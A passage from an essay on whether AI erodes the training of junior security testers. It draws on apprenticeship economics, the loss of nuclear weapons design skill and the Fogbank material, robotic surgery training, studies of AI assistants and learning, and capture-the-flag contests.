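The trainee's output therefore grows at the interest rate until it reaches 1. The firm's revenue is the sum of each year's output, discounted back to the start of training. Later output is larger but the firm waits longer for it, and the two effects cancel exactly, so every year of training is worth e^(−rT). Over T years the firm collects T·e^(−rT). A longer course gives the firm more years of revenue but forces it to start the trainee at a lower level. Revenue is highest when T = 1/r, where the trainee's initial output is e^(−1), or about 37% of a graduate's. Garicano and Rayo call this the 1/e rule. The firm gives away the first 37% because a trainee who knows nothing has no means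 of paying, and the trainee earns the rest through work.

With an interest rate of 25%, training lasts four years. The trainee's output, as a fraction of a graduate's, starts at 0.37 and rises to 0.47 after one year, 0.61 after two, 0.78 after three and 1 at graduation. The firm collects the equivalent of 1.47 years of a graduate's output. It would collect 1.21 years' worth if training lasted two years and 1.08 if it lasted eight.

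Garicano and Rayo explain in the 2013 version why the firm pays no wages above living costs. A little extra money might persuade the trainee to stay, but it is cheaper for the firm to keep that money and teach the next lesson earlier. The trainee is no worse off, output rises sooner, and the firm keeps the gain. The firm also teaches everything in the end, because the trainee stays to graduate, and holding back knowledge for good would make graduation worth less.

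This arrangement is wasteful because the firm in the model could teach everything on the first day but deliberately spreads the lessons out. In the 25% example, the delay destroys about a quarter of the value that immediate training would have created, and the firm and the trainee split the rest equally. The formula also gives implausible lengths at ordinary interest rates. At 5%, training would last twenty years, and no security firm keeps a junior tester that long. *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (Fudenberg and Rayo, 2017) partly explains the discrepancy. A firm can also require long hours in return for training, and if it pushes trainees to work too hard at skilled tasks, training lasts less than 1/r years. The formula is more useful for showing whether training gets longer or shorter when conditions change than for predicting its length.

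Trainees can also do unskilled work in return for their training. Fudenberg and Rayo cite a 1992 study of surgical trainees who averaged 98 hours a week in hospital, about 20 of them on menial tasks. Garicano notes that a law firm can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review. In a security firm, trainees might rerun a scan overnight or turn a colleague's notes into a client report. AI threatens this exchange because it can do the same work for very little money.

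### When AI does the junior work

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) add AI to their earlier model. AI can now do the work of a trainee with little knowledge, so a trainee becomes useful only after learning enough to outperform AI. AI may also make a fully trained person more productive. Which effect is larger depends on the expertise leverage ratio, which is a fully trained person's output divided by the output of a trainee who knows just enough to outperform AI.

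Training keeps its old length as long as the ratio is above e. Without AI, the firm gives a trainee enough knowledge on the first day to produce 1/e of a graduate's output. If AI's level is lower than that, AI replaces only work that the trainee would never have done. If AI's level is higher, a trainee who starts at 1/e is worth less than the software, so the firm has to start the trainee at AI's level, which is 1 divided by the ratio, and has less knowledge left to sell. With that starting point, the condition for staying gives a training length of ln(ratio)/r, where ln is the natural logarithm.

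The table keeps the interest rate at 25% and a graduate's output at 1. Revenue is in years of a graduate's output.

| Expertise leverage ratio | Trainee's starting output | Length of training | Firm's discounted revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.37 | 4 years | 1.47 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.8 years | 1.39 |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.7 years | 0.61 |

When the ratio falls from 4 to 2, training shrinks by nearly a third, but the firm loses only 6% of its revenue. The losses become serious as AI gets close to the graduate's level. At a ratio of 1.2, revenue is less than half what it was, and any fixed cost of taking someone on may make training unprofitable. For example, if supervision and equipment for a trainee cost the firm a year of a graduate's output, training becomes unprofitable when the ratio drops to about 1.4. According to *AI and the Future of Talent* (Garicano, 2025), a set of conference slides,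 high onboarding costs likewise make collapse more likely when the ratio is below e.

A ratio above e guarantees that training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Training can also be more profitable than before when the ratio is below e, because AI may have raised a graduate's output, which the table holds fixed. With a ratio of 2 and a graduate who produces 20% more than before, the firm would collect 1.66, more than the original 1.47. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes the two effects as a race between a rising floor and a rising ceiling.

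The ratio would be hard to measure, partly because its definition varies. In another version of their abstract, Garicano and Rayo divide the value of a graduate who uses AI by what AI produces alone. The two definitions agree if a novice who barely beats AI produces about as much as AI does, but not if AI also helps that novice. Suppose AI alone finds 10 serious flaws a month, a novice who barely beats it finds 12 with its help, and an expert finds 30. The ratio is 3 when the expert's output is divided by AI's and 2.5 when it is divided by the novice's, and e (about 2.72) lies between them.

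The model probably overstates beginners' prospects, because in it a firm can train them to any level instantly and at no cost. This hardly matters if AI's level is low. But with a ratio of 1.2, a trainee starting from nothing would have to reach 83% of an expert's output before being any use to the firm. For a skill learned through practice, that might take years, and someone would have to pay the trainee's living costs during that time.

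### The same number of jobs under weaker mentors

Enrique Ide, an economist at IESE Business School in Spain, considers all firms and trainees together, rather than one firm and one trainee as Garicano and Rayo do. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) shows that automation can damage a profession's skill even if every beginner still finds a job.

In Ide's model, people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Novices start out identical but experts differ in skill, and a novice inherits the skill of the expert they work for. Each working expert needs several novices for routine tasks, and the least skilled experts hire nobody. Automation reduces the number of novices each expert needs. The novices the best experts no longer need go to work for less skilled experts, who could not previously afford to hire.

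Suppose that four novices work for an expert of skill 10 and that novices eventually match the skill of whoever trains them. The next generation will have four experts with an average skill of 10. Now suppose the expert buys a tool that does half the routine work and keeps only two novices, while the other two find jobs with an expert of skill 5. All four still have jobs, but the next generation's average skill will be 7.5. The two trained by the weaker expert will also be worse mentors, so their own novices will be less skilled too.

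Output still rises at first, since the machines do their tasks better than novices did and more experts are at work. In Ide's example, machines are twice as productive as novices, and a tool cuts the number of novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2. Output immediately jumps by 68%, but growth drops from about 30% per generation to about 10%. By the third generation, output is slightly lower than it would have been without the tool, and the gap then widens. The values are invented, so the timing means little, but an early gain and a later loss follow whenever the best experts train fewer people.

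In principle, novices could prevent this by paying the best experts to keep them on, since the training is worth a great deal to them. But novices have no money and can't borrow, so the best experts turn them away even at a wage of zero. When these experts decide whether to buy the tool, they ignore most of the future value of the experts they would have trained, because nobody can pay them for it. Ide shows that automation can then leave society worse off overall if people care enough about later generations.

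Automation can also increase the need for beginners. If a tool saves an expert enough supervision time, the expert can take on more projects and may need more beginners in total, even with fewer on each. Technology can also create new work for beginners, as AI red teaming has. In one extension of Ide's model, automating tasks that teach nothing does not harm the transfer of skill. A red team could let AI format its reports and still have beginners confirm colleagues' findings, although confirming a finding may be just as easy to automate.

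Ide thinks the evidence so far points towards displacement. In one study he cites, firms that adopted generative AI reduced junior employment by 9% relative to other firms. In another, early-career employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% in relative terms. A Danish study found little measurable effect on earnings. These studies don't show where the juniors went, which is the subject of the model, and Ide has only press reports of graduates settling for smaller firms. The best support comes from an older study, which found that economists who entered the job market in a weak year started at lower-ranked institutions and produced less research for years afterwards.

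Security could lose skill in the same way without anyone noticing. A beginner who would have joined a leading red team might instead join a company that runs a scanner and puts its own logo on the results. Both jobs have "junior penetration tester" in the title, so even a careful count of job adverts would not show the difference.

### How close AI is to the expert

To apply Garicano and Rayo's model to attack work, someone would have to measure the ratio, and in 2025 nobody had done so for any occupation. Garicano told Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, that the paper was theoretical and that he hoped others would estimate the ratio. He shared his interviewer's concern that any estimate would soon be out of date.

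Tests of AI's attack ability provide only part of the data needed to calculate the ratio. If a model works alone against a set of target systems, researchers can measure what AI produces by itself. They would also have to give an expert the same model and targets and count how much more the two find together. Comparing the model with an unaided expert makes the ratio too low because it leaves out the help that experts get from AI.

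Anthropic's description of Claude Mythos Preview only ranks the model above nearly everyone. That ranking can't be used to calculate the ratio of serious flaws the best testers find with the model to those it finds alone. If they find three times as many, the ratio is 3 and training stays the same length. If they find a tenth more, the ratio is 1.1 and training lasts about five months at the 25% rate.

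The ranking suggests that if only the most skilled people outperform the model, a trainee would need to become better than most working professionals before being worth hiring to find vulnerabilities. But testers also agree with clients on what they may test, persuade receptionists to let them in, and stop a test before it takes down a payment system. A beginner could be useful at some of these tasks well before matching the model at finding flaws, so the ratio is probably higher for the whole job than for its most technical part.

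AI also keeps improving. In his Silicon Continent essay, Garicano describes a "supervision threshold", below which people compete with AI and above which they can direct and correct it. One of his examples of work above the threshold was knowing when AI-written code contains subtle security flaws. That work looked safe from AI when law firms were adopting OpenAI's o3 model, but it is much less safe now. A course designed to bring beginners up to the threshold could be out of date before its first students finish.

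Ide's model applies more loosely to security, because the outcome depends on how the best teams use the time AI saves them. A red team that now does a month's work in a week could take on four times as many clients and keep all its juniors, or serve the same clients with a quarter of the staff. Tight security budgets make staff cuts more likely, though cheaper tests might attract clients who couldn't afford one before.

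### Whether experts need successors

If AI becomes better at attack than any person, a shortage of trained people may not matter. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, argue that AI differs from earlier automation because it can acquire tacit knowledge and apply it at scale. Knowledge held by a machine isn't lost when someone retires, and nobody has to pass it on to an apprentice. In one scenario in Garicano's slides, AI works alone at expert level, and organisations keep only a few "super-experts" for problems it can't solve. He wrote in September 2025 that generative AI was still largely at a basic level, but that is no longer a convincing objection to this scenario.

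The argument is stronger in security than in most fields, because a successful attack is easy to check. Someone who could not have found the flaw can still see that the AI copied a file it should not have been able to reach. Garicano's case for human experts is based on his assumption that people must know more than AI to correct it. When Epoch AI's interviewer pointed out that AI can often do hard things easily, Garicano accepted that the analysis would change if AI did all the difficult tasks and anybody could correct the rest.

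The usual reply is that someone must judge the AI's work. In security, this argument is strongest when the AI finds nothing. The owner of the online shop can't tell from an empty report whether the site is sound or the AI looked in the wrong places, and the novice who spent a day on the login boxes couldn't tell either. People also have to decide whether a finding matters to the particular business and whether the test did any damage.

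A second AI could do some of this checking, and might well do it better than a mediocre human. But two models trained on similar material may miss the same things, and somebody still has to decide whether the checker is good enough to trust. That is a reason to keep some excellent judges, but it does not show that the field needs as many people as it has now. Even those few judges have to start as beginners, and an employer can't know at the start which of ten recruits will become excellent.

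Another reason to keep training people is that a break in training would not show at first, because today's experts will be around for years. Garicano worries about who will supervise AI in ten or fifteen years. If employers keep training and AI turns out not to need human judges, they will have wasted some salaries and some years of the trainees' time. If they stop and AI does need human judges, they will have to rebuild the skill with few people left to teach it. Stopping looks like the worse mistake, but an individual employer wouldn't suffer most of the harm, which is again the problem Becker described.

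### What the models leave out

Both models treat the employer as the main source of skill. Fudenberg and Rayo assume that the trainee has no other way to get knowledge. Ide lets people develop some skill on their own in two extensions of his model, but he regards trial and error as an inefficient substitute for a mentor. He cites a study of a large American company in which young software engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. Fudenberg, Georgiadis and Rayo (2021) find it plausible that a novice learns little without the master's active help.

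This assumption is doubtful for attack skills, because beginners can break into practice systems at home, for little or no money, and see at once whether they have succeeded. Under the 2013 version of the 1/e rule, if a novice can already produce more than 1/e of a graduate's output, the firm skips the free first lesson and sells only the rest. A self-taught tester who can produce half as much as an expert would train for 2.8 years at the 25% rate, the same as a trainee who starts at that level because of AI.

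Self-teaching matters even more once AI has raised the starting level. An employer can't recover the cost of the years someone needs to become better than AI, so a beginner who spends those years learning at home saves the firm that money. But the beginner then bears the cost and may not be able to afford it, and someone with rent to pay and a full-time job will take much longer. A trainee who can keep learning alone also has less reason to stay for more training, so the firm gets less work in return for teaching them. Self-teaching may therefore make employers more willing to hire people who are already skilled, but less able to profit from training them.

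AI itself could teach beginners. Ide suggests that it could show them a wide range of examples and answer their questions on demand. Garicano told Epoch AI that when their AI assistant was switched off, the customer service agents seemed to keep some of what they had learned. Handling a customer's complaint is easier than attacking an unfamiliar system, but the result is some evidence that people can learn from a tool that does part of their work.

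The models also leave out generosity. They assume that experts teach only for gain, but many security people publish methods and answer strangers' questions for free. Some of this builds a reputation, so an economist could easily include it in a model. Even so, it lets beginners learn from experts they have done no work for.

### Paying for training another way

The economists' remedies follow from their account of what has gone wrong. If trainees can no longer pay with junior work, they could pay later, by agreeing to work for low wages for a period after training. Rayo mentions this to Kellogg Insight and admits that it comes at a significant cost to the apprentice. It also needs a way of stopping people from leaving, the very thing that the 1/e rule takes to be impossible. (Some government scholarships already require service in return for training.)

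Loans for training are hard to get because, as Becker noted, trainees can't offer their future skills as collateral. Investors could instead take a share of a trainee's later earnings, but Garicano told Epoch AI that this rarely works, because people who have sold part of their future income have less reason to earn it. The one exception he could think of was professional football, where a club that trained a player can collect a fee when another club signs him. A testing firm gets no such fee when a rival hires a red teamer it trained.

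Governments could pay part of the cost of training beginners. In his Silicon Continent essay, Garicano cites Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme, which refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training. He also suggests that competitors share training costs through an industry consortium, so that poaching would matter less because every member would have paid. Ide would direct subsidies to junior posts with excellent mentors, because the number of posts is not the problem in his model. That would be difficult to administer in security because officials would have to identify excellent red teams, and much of those teams' best work is confidential.

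Ide also mentions taxes or limits on tools that automate entry-level work, but these seem a poor fit for security. A tax might persuade a law firm to keep its juniors on contract review. In security, criminals would not pay the tax, and a defender who sorted alerts by hand to preserve a training post would be slower than the attackers.

Universities could train students beyond AI's level before employers hire them. Rayo prefers this to subsidies and recommends teaching broad principles, which help people direct AI and judge its output. University training is probably the cheapest remedy for employers, since students or taxpayers would pay for the unproductive years. But as AI improves, students would need more years of training, and degrees can't keep getting longer.

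Finally, firms could change what juniors do. Garicano suggests that companies might hire fewer beginners and train them by having them review AI's output. In a red team, a junior could take a report in which the AI found nothing, choose one part of the system it had barely examined, and spend a day testing it with an expert nearby. The firm would get a second look at the places where AI's work is hardest to check, and the junior would again be doing useful work in exchange for training.

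## Weapons design, surgery and programming when beginners lose practice

The economists' models predict what happens when novices stop doing junior work, and this has already happened in some professions. American nuclear weapons designers had to stop testing because of a political decision, and trainee surgeons lost much of their work when surgical robots were introduced. More recently, programmers and doctors have begun to use AI that does part of their job, and researchers have measured what they learn or forget.

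### Bomb designers without tests

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented. Written knowledge, such as the physics in university libraries, lasts, but a skill dies out if people stop practising it and train no successors.

The study, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, mostly Los Alamos and Livermore in the United States. The two sociologists had no security clearance, so they avoided the details of any weapon and asked how designers worked.

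By the late 1980s, weapons designers were simulating explosions with computer programs of between 100,000 and a million lines. One designer said that the programs accounted for 95% of the physics at best and sometimes only 50%. Designers adjusted each program until it reproduced the results of past tests, and sometimes nobody knew why a program gave the right answer. They considered a prediction pretty good if the real explosion came within 25% of it.

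Weapons designers used judgement to decide which parts of a program to trust, which approximations were safe, and whether a scratch on a component mattered. At Livermore they ruled on 150 to 200 such blemishes a month for each type of weapon. One designer tried to put all this into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic". A newcomer with the right physics degree took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, working beside senior designers who reviewed every proposal. One designer guessed that one idea in twenty reached a test, and had seen men in tears over ideas that did not. The whole country had about fifty to seventy good designers.

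MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at countries that had tried to copy a bomb. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of an American weapon from the spy Klaus Fuchs, yet needed four years to build its own version, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. The British took five years, even though they had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. This resembles Collins's finding that nobody built the laser from papers alone, but it is weaker evidence because both countries also had to create an industry to produce the nuclear material, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. Every other country's first test also seems to have worked, which MacKenzie and Spinardi admit counts against a strong version of their argument.

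Their best evidence on fading skill comes from a voluntary three-year pause in testing that began in 1958. Designers who worked through it recalled that people came to trust their calculations more as the pause went on, especially the young, once "the old timers have left". After testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that the laboratory had badly underestimated how ageing affected its weapons. Designers had grown more confident during the pause because no test could prove them wrong, though nobody had become noticeably worse at the work.

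MacKenzie and Spinardi expected a permanent ban to have the same effect on a larger scale, because modern simulations look so convincing. They thought that if design and testing stopped for about two generations, a country that wanted new weapons would have to repeat much of the inventing.

"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" includes several objections to its own argument. Some of the designers interviewed were campaigning against a test ban, which gave them a strong reason to describe their judgement as irreplaceable. American weapons were also unusually finely tuned, and simpler ones would tolerate more mistakes. Anyone starting again would know that the task was possible, which the first designers did not, and could hire people from civilian nuclear power. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, had argued in the 1970s that a crude weapon needed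 no rare skill, though he later co-authored a more cautious analysis.

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. According to Discover's *Testing Nuclear Weapons is More Important Than Ever*, many older scientists doubted that computer models could replace tests. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos at the time, recalled telling the designers, "Well that's just too damn bad."

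### The material that came out too clean

A few years later, the weapons complex did find that it had forgotten how to make something it needed, a secret material code-named Fogbank that is used inside the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. A plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s and then stopped. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, needed more of it to refurbish the W76. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who understood it had retired or left. The production buildings were also gone, except for a small pilot plant.

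The agency knew that this was one of the biggest risks in the programme. It planned to open a new plant two years early, practise in the pilot plant meanwhile, and develop a substitute material in case both failed. But the new plant opened about a year late, and the pilot plant's money went to other programmes. The agency shelved the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. In March 2007 it discovered that the final batches were faulty, and the first refurbished warhead arrived a year late, in September 2008.

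The trouble cost $69 million, a little over 2% of the W76 programme's estimated cost. Of this, $24 million paid for keeping the assembly plant on standby, partly so that its technicians would not lose their skills while they had nothing to assemble.

The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* uses a 2009 article from Los Alamos to explain what had gone wrong. Staff had reconstructed the process from old records, but their version produced a purer material than the original, and the warhead needed the impurity. A team that had kept making Fogbank by the old method would have preserved the impurity, whether or not anyone knew that it mattered. Continuous practice can therefore preserve things that even excellent notes would leave out.

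Some newspaper reports took the delay as proof that the country was losing its weapons expertise. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which campaigns for smaller arsenals, replied that the auditors had described terrible management but no lack of expertise. *Curating the Stockpile*, by another campaign group, Nuclear Watch New Mexico, pointed out that the agency remade Fogbank once it gave the job some priority, and argued that the loss of Fogbank was therefore no reason to design new warheads.

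The audit supports part of each view. The agency had to relearn the process because the experts had left, and it had too little time to do so because it managed the plan badly. But the campaigners are right that the loss wasn't permanent, since a rich organisation with a clear test of success recovered the skill in about eight years.

### How Los Alamos keeps its designers in practice

The laboratories started preparing for the loss of testing well before the Fogbank trouble. *Learning the business* (Laird, 2025) describes a three-year course in weapons science that Los Alamos set up in 1996 for 10 to 15 students at a time. The students are already employees and spend up to 20 hours a week on it, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026). Over eight years the laboratory has also recorded more than 100 videos of experts, many close to retirement, explaining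 how they reached decisions. An AI tool now searches more than two million of the laboratory's old documents.

For *Knowledge transfer*, Bartman (2021) interviewed five former employees of Rocky Flats, the closed Colorado plant that once made the plutonium cores of almost all American warheads. All five had gone on to work at Los Alamos, which was preparing to make cores itself and valued their experience. One had retired in 2006 and returned as a contractor, mainly to pass on what he knew.

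Weapons designers practise by setting off mock components, in which another metal replaces the plutonium, and taking X-ray images of the implosion. These experiments can take years, and one that began in 2017 took eight. Los Alamos is also designing the W93, the country's first new warhead in nearly thirty years, which gives newcomers a real design to work on. The team records the reasons for its decisions so that the next team won't have to guess them.

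It is hard to tell how well all this has worked. A Los Alamos physicist told the laboratory's magazine that people in weapons design physics take 5 to 10 years to become truly productive, almost exactly what MacKenzie and Spinardi heard around 1990. Thirty years of courses, recordings and faster computers don't seem to have shortened the apprenticeship. Ron Cosimi, a former test director, says that knowledge used to go "from one brain to another, and now a lot of it is gone". But GAO found that by 2007 the laboratory's simulations had improved enough to give it more confidence in a substitute for Fogbank. Simulations may now replace some of the old judgement, or people may simply trust them more, as they did after 1958. Nobody outside the laboratories can find out which without a full test.

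### When the robot holds the tissue

Trainee surgeons lost practice while the amount of work was growing, unlike weapons designers, who lost it because the work stopped. According to figures quoted by UC Santa Barbara, American surgeons performed more than 693,000 robot-assisted operations in 2017, 73% more than in 2012.

Matt Beane, who studies work and technology at that university, spent two years studying how trainees learned to use the robots. In *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022), Beane recalls watching 94 operations at five hospitals, for a total of 478 hours. They included both traditional open surgery and robotic surgery, so Beane could compare the two. Beane then interviewed senior surgeons at another 13 leading teaching hospitals, along with trainees whom those surgeons rated as either high-performing or average.

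In an open operation, the surgeon makes a cut large enough to work in and needs others to hold the edges apart, pull tissue tight for cutting, clear away blood and trim the stitches. Trainees do these jobs from early on, and with their hands beside the surgeon's they can feel how hard to pull. Later the surgeon lets them close the wound, then make simple cuts, then do longer parts of the operation. The surgeon stands across the table and can take over immediately.

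In a robotic operation, the surgeon sits at a console away from the patient and controls several mechanical arms that enter through small cuts. One arm carries the camera, and another can hold tissue still for as long as needed while the surgeon works with the others. The robot has therefore taken over most of the work of holding the camera and tissue. Someone still stands beside the patient to change instruments and use suction, but learns little about cutting and sewing from doing so. For a trainee to operate, the surgeon must hand over the controls and stop operating.

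A surgeon needs the trainee's help in open surgery but not in robotic surgery, where letting the trainee take the controls slows the operation. Because the patient is under anaesthetic, many surgeons allow this only briefly or not at all. Trainees therefore lose the simpler tasks they used to learn on, and the practice that remains is work in which mistakes are more serious. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that residents (trainees in American hospitals) get "ten to twenty times less practice".

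A minority of trainees became good at robotic surgery anyway, and *Shadow Learning* (2018), Beane's paper on the study, describes how. They generally combined three habits. They specialised in robotic surgery early, as students or junior trainees, and gave it time that they should have spent on general training. They rehearsed away from patients, spending long hours on simulators and watching recordings of operations, including some on YouTube. They also looked for chances to operate at the edge of their ability with little supervision, although hospital rules called for an expert to watch closely. Hospitals neither punished these habits nor openly approved of them.

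Early specialists got more practice and other trainees got less, because a surgeon with a few minutes of console time to give away will prefer a trainee who can already use the robot. The others still finished their training, and some went on to use robots at hospitals that assumed they knew how. The specialists knew less about other kinds of surgery. Unsupervised practice put patients at risk, since a struggling trainee takes longer and may not recognise a mistake. Beane did not measure patient outcomes, so the size of that risk is unknown. The interviews covered only leading hospitals, where trainees may have had more robots to practise on than elsewhere, or more competition for them.

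Training produced some surgeons skilled in robotic surgery each year, but too few to meet the growing demand. Anyone who looked only at the best graduates would have concluded that training still worked.

### Learning with an assistant that knows the answer

Researchers can study the effect of AI assistants more directly by giving them to some people and not to others. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, did this in a trial for Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools. They recruited 52 programmers, mostly junior, who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Each had to write two short programs with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to produce the correct code, and the other half had only the instructions and ordinary web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

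The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. The programmers without AI had run into more errors, typically three compared with one, and had needed to understand each error to fix it. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some had spent so long writing questions to the assistant that they saved no time.

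Scores seemed to depend heavily on how participants used the assistant. Those who handed over the coding, or kept asking the AI to fix their errors, averaged below 40%. Those who asked it to explain ideas, or had it write code and then questioned it until they understood, averaged 65% or more. But each group had only a few people, and participants chose their own approaches, so the curious ones might have scored well with any tool or without one.

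The trial was small, and because the quiz came straight after the task, the results can't show what people remember after a year on the job. The assistant was also an early kind that only responded to questions. Current coding agents can do the whole task without being asked, so a passive learner probably has even less to remember.

Experienced people may lose skill too. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help spot polyps in the bowel. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies before the study. After the AI arrived, the doctors used it for only some examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its arrival and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at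 least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

A drop of six percentage points in three months is alarming, but it may be too fast to be a loss of skill. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when the tool was off, which would be easier to correct. The centres also performed nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, so tiredness could explain part of the drop. Nobody randomly assigned doctors or centres to work without the tool altogether, so the patients or the working conditions may have changed in other ways.

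A trial in a Turkish high school points to a possible remedy, a chatbot that gives hints instead of answers. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which nearly a thousand students practiced mathematics in groups. Students with a plain chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than those with only their books and notes, but then did 17% worse in an exam without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints based on teachers' notes did even better on the practice problems, but only about as well as the book group in the exam.

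The best evidence of a lasting gain comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company that sold business software. The company introduced an AI assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. During live chats, the assistant suggested replies similar to those that had tended to solve customers' problems in past conversations. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour. Those with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as those with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

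Two further findings suggest that the novices learned something rather than just reading good answers off a screen. The weaker agents' writing came to resemble that of the best agents. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it for a while still handled chats faster than they had before getting it. The breakdowns were rare, and handling chats faster is not the same as understanding the software, but the programmers in Anthropic's trial showed no comparable benefit. With the assistant, the best agents worked slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

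The support agents probably had more left to do than the programmers. An agent who received a suggestion still had to decide whether it suited an annoyed customer, then saw the result within a minute, and repeated this for months. A programmer who pasted in working code saw only the finished code, watched it run and moved on. The novice agents were watching an expert's choices in use, much as the tailors' apprentices were.

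### What an attacker can practise at home

Beginners learning to attack computers have a big advantage over trainee surgeons, because a copy of a web server behaves just like the real one, while a surgical simulator only resembles a patient. They can install a version with known flaws on an old laptop, break it, and restore it in a minute. Unsupervised struggle put patients at risk in the hospitals Beane studied, but at home it harms nobody as long as beginners attack only their own machines.

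The loss of junior posts should therefore damage attack skills less than the robot damaged surgical training, but it might have a similar effect on who succeeds. The surgical trainees who succeeded had given up other things to learn the robot, and people with free evenings and no dependants will find it easier to teach themselves hacking. An employer who meets only those who succeed might not notice how many others dropped out.

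Some attack work resembles surgery. Nobody can learn at home how a hospital's network behaves during a test, or how a nervous client reacts to the first serious finding. A senior tester has to give a junior some control over a real system, where a mistake could stop the client's business. If AI now does the scanning and drafts the report, the senior has less need of a junior and, like the surgeon at the console, would be doing the junior a favour by letting them take over.

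Testers can still try an attack and see whether it works, a check that the weapons designers lost. Criminals also keep trying attacks, so a break-in at a client may show a red team that it has grown overconfident. The check is weaker when a test finds nothing, because a client may go years without a break-in through luck alone. The testers then grow more confident each year without new evidence, as the weapons designers did after 1958.

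AI makes it easier to practise at home, but also easier to practise without learning much. The novice at the shop's login page could now ask an AI to test it and find out within minutes that old reset links still work. That would help the shop, but the novice would have skipped the failed guesses. Anthropic's trial suggests that people learn to find faults partly by struggling with them. The novice would probably learn more by writing down three guesses and testing them before asking the AI what it would have tried and why.

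A security firm could also copy the support company and train an assistant on its best people's work. The support company had many recorded chats, and software could identify which ones had gone well. Few security firms have such records, because contracts keep client work secret and reports leave out failed guesses. To pass on the expert's habit of abandoning the login boxes after ten minutes, a firm would have to record those ten minutes as well as the finding, and get the client's permission to use both.

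## Capture-the-flag competitions

Many people who practise attacks at home do it for capture-the-flag (CTF) contests, which began in the mid-1990s at DEF CON, an American hacker conference. The organisers build systems with deliberate flaws and hide a short piece of text, the flag, inside each one. A player who breaks in submits the flag on the contest website to score points.

Most contests use the Jeopardy format, named after the American quiz show. Players see a board of separate puzzles, called challenges, in categories such as cryptography and web security, and can usually attempt them in any order. A challenge might consist of a scrambled message and the program that scrambled it. The answers don't depend on what other teams do, so the challenges can still be solved after the contest, and many organisers leave them online for years.

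In an attack-defence contest, every team runs its own copy of the same flawed services on a shared network. A team that finds a flaw can repair its own copy and steal flags from teams that haven't. SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025) describes the scoring at DEF CON. At regular intervals, called ticks, the organisers' computers check which flags each team has stolen and plant new ones. Teams also earn points for defending their services and for keeping them running, so a team that shuts its services down to protect them forfeits points. This format needs all the teams online at once, which makes it hard to organise and of little use for practising alone. Even DEF CON uses a Jeopardy round to pick its finalists, twelve teams in 2025.

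### Fail, read, try again

In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, written for the security company OtterSec, Debono (2026) writes that players learn mostly by failing. They attempt a challenge, fail, and read someone else's write-up. After doing this enough times, they publish write-ups too, and often go on to write challenges for others.

*HackEd*, a 2021 review of online hacking exercises by Votipka, Zhang and Mazurek, describes a challenge that many beginners must have failed. The challenge opens on a login page with the hint "login as admin", but the flaw is in a search page that appears only after the player registers an ordinary account. Votipka and colleagues rightly call the hint misleading. Still, a beginner who wastes an afternoon on the login form and then reads the write-up learns that whoever solved the challenge explored the site first, which is what the novice at the online shop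 needed to learn. The beginner can also compare their recent failed attempts with the solution.

Contests also give players a reason to join a team, and later a better one. In *The CTF scene is dead*, Kabir (2026) recalls starting in 2021, the year Kabir began university, winning Australia's largest contest several times with one team, and then joining an international team that regularly finished in the top ten at prestigious events. A newcomer can join a team like that without first being hired by an employer, and can take the easier challenges while stronger players work on the hard ones, much as the tailors' apprentices started with buttons.

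Kabir won that first contest in two hours, so his story is weak evidence about ordinary beginners. Those who get stuck and quit rarely write essays about it. In *I'm trying to learn. . . and I'm shooting myself in the foot*, Mattei, Pellegrini and colleagues observed 37 beginners trying to exploit 51 flawed programs. The researchers wanted to know where people got stuck, because beginners often become frustrated and quit despite plenty of help online.

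### What the exercises leave out

Votipka and colleagues found 45 public hacking exercises in 2019, including picoCTF and Hack The Box, and examined 31 of them. They worked through 313 challenges, checked each exercise for 30 teaching practices recommended in research on learning, and heard from the organisers of 15.

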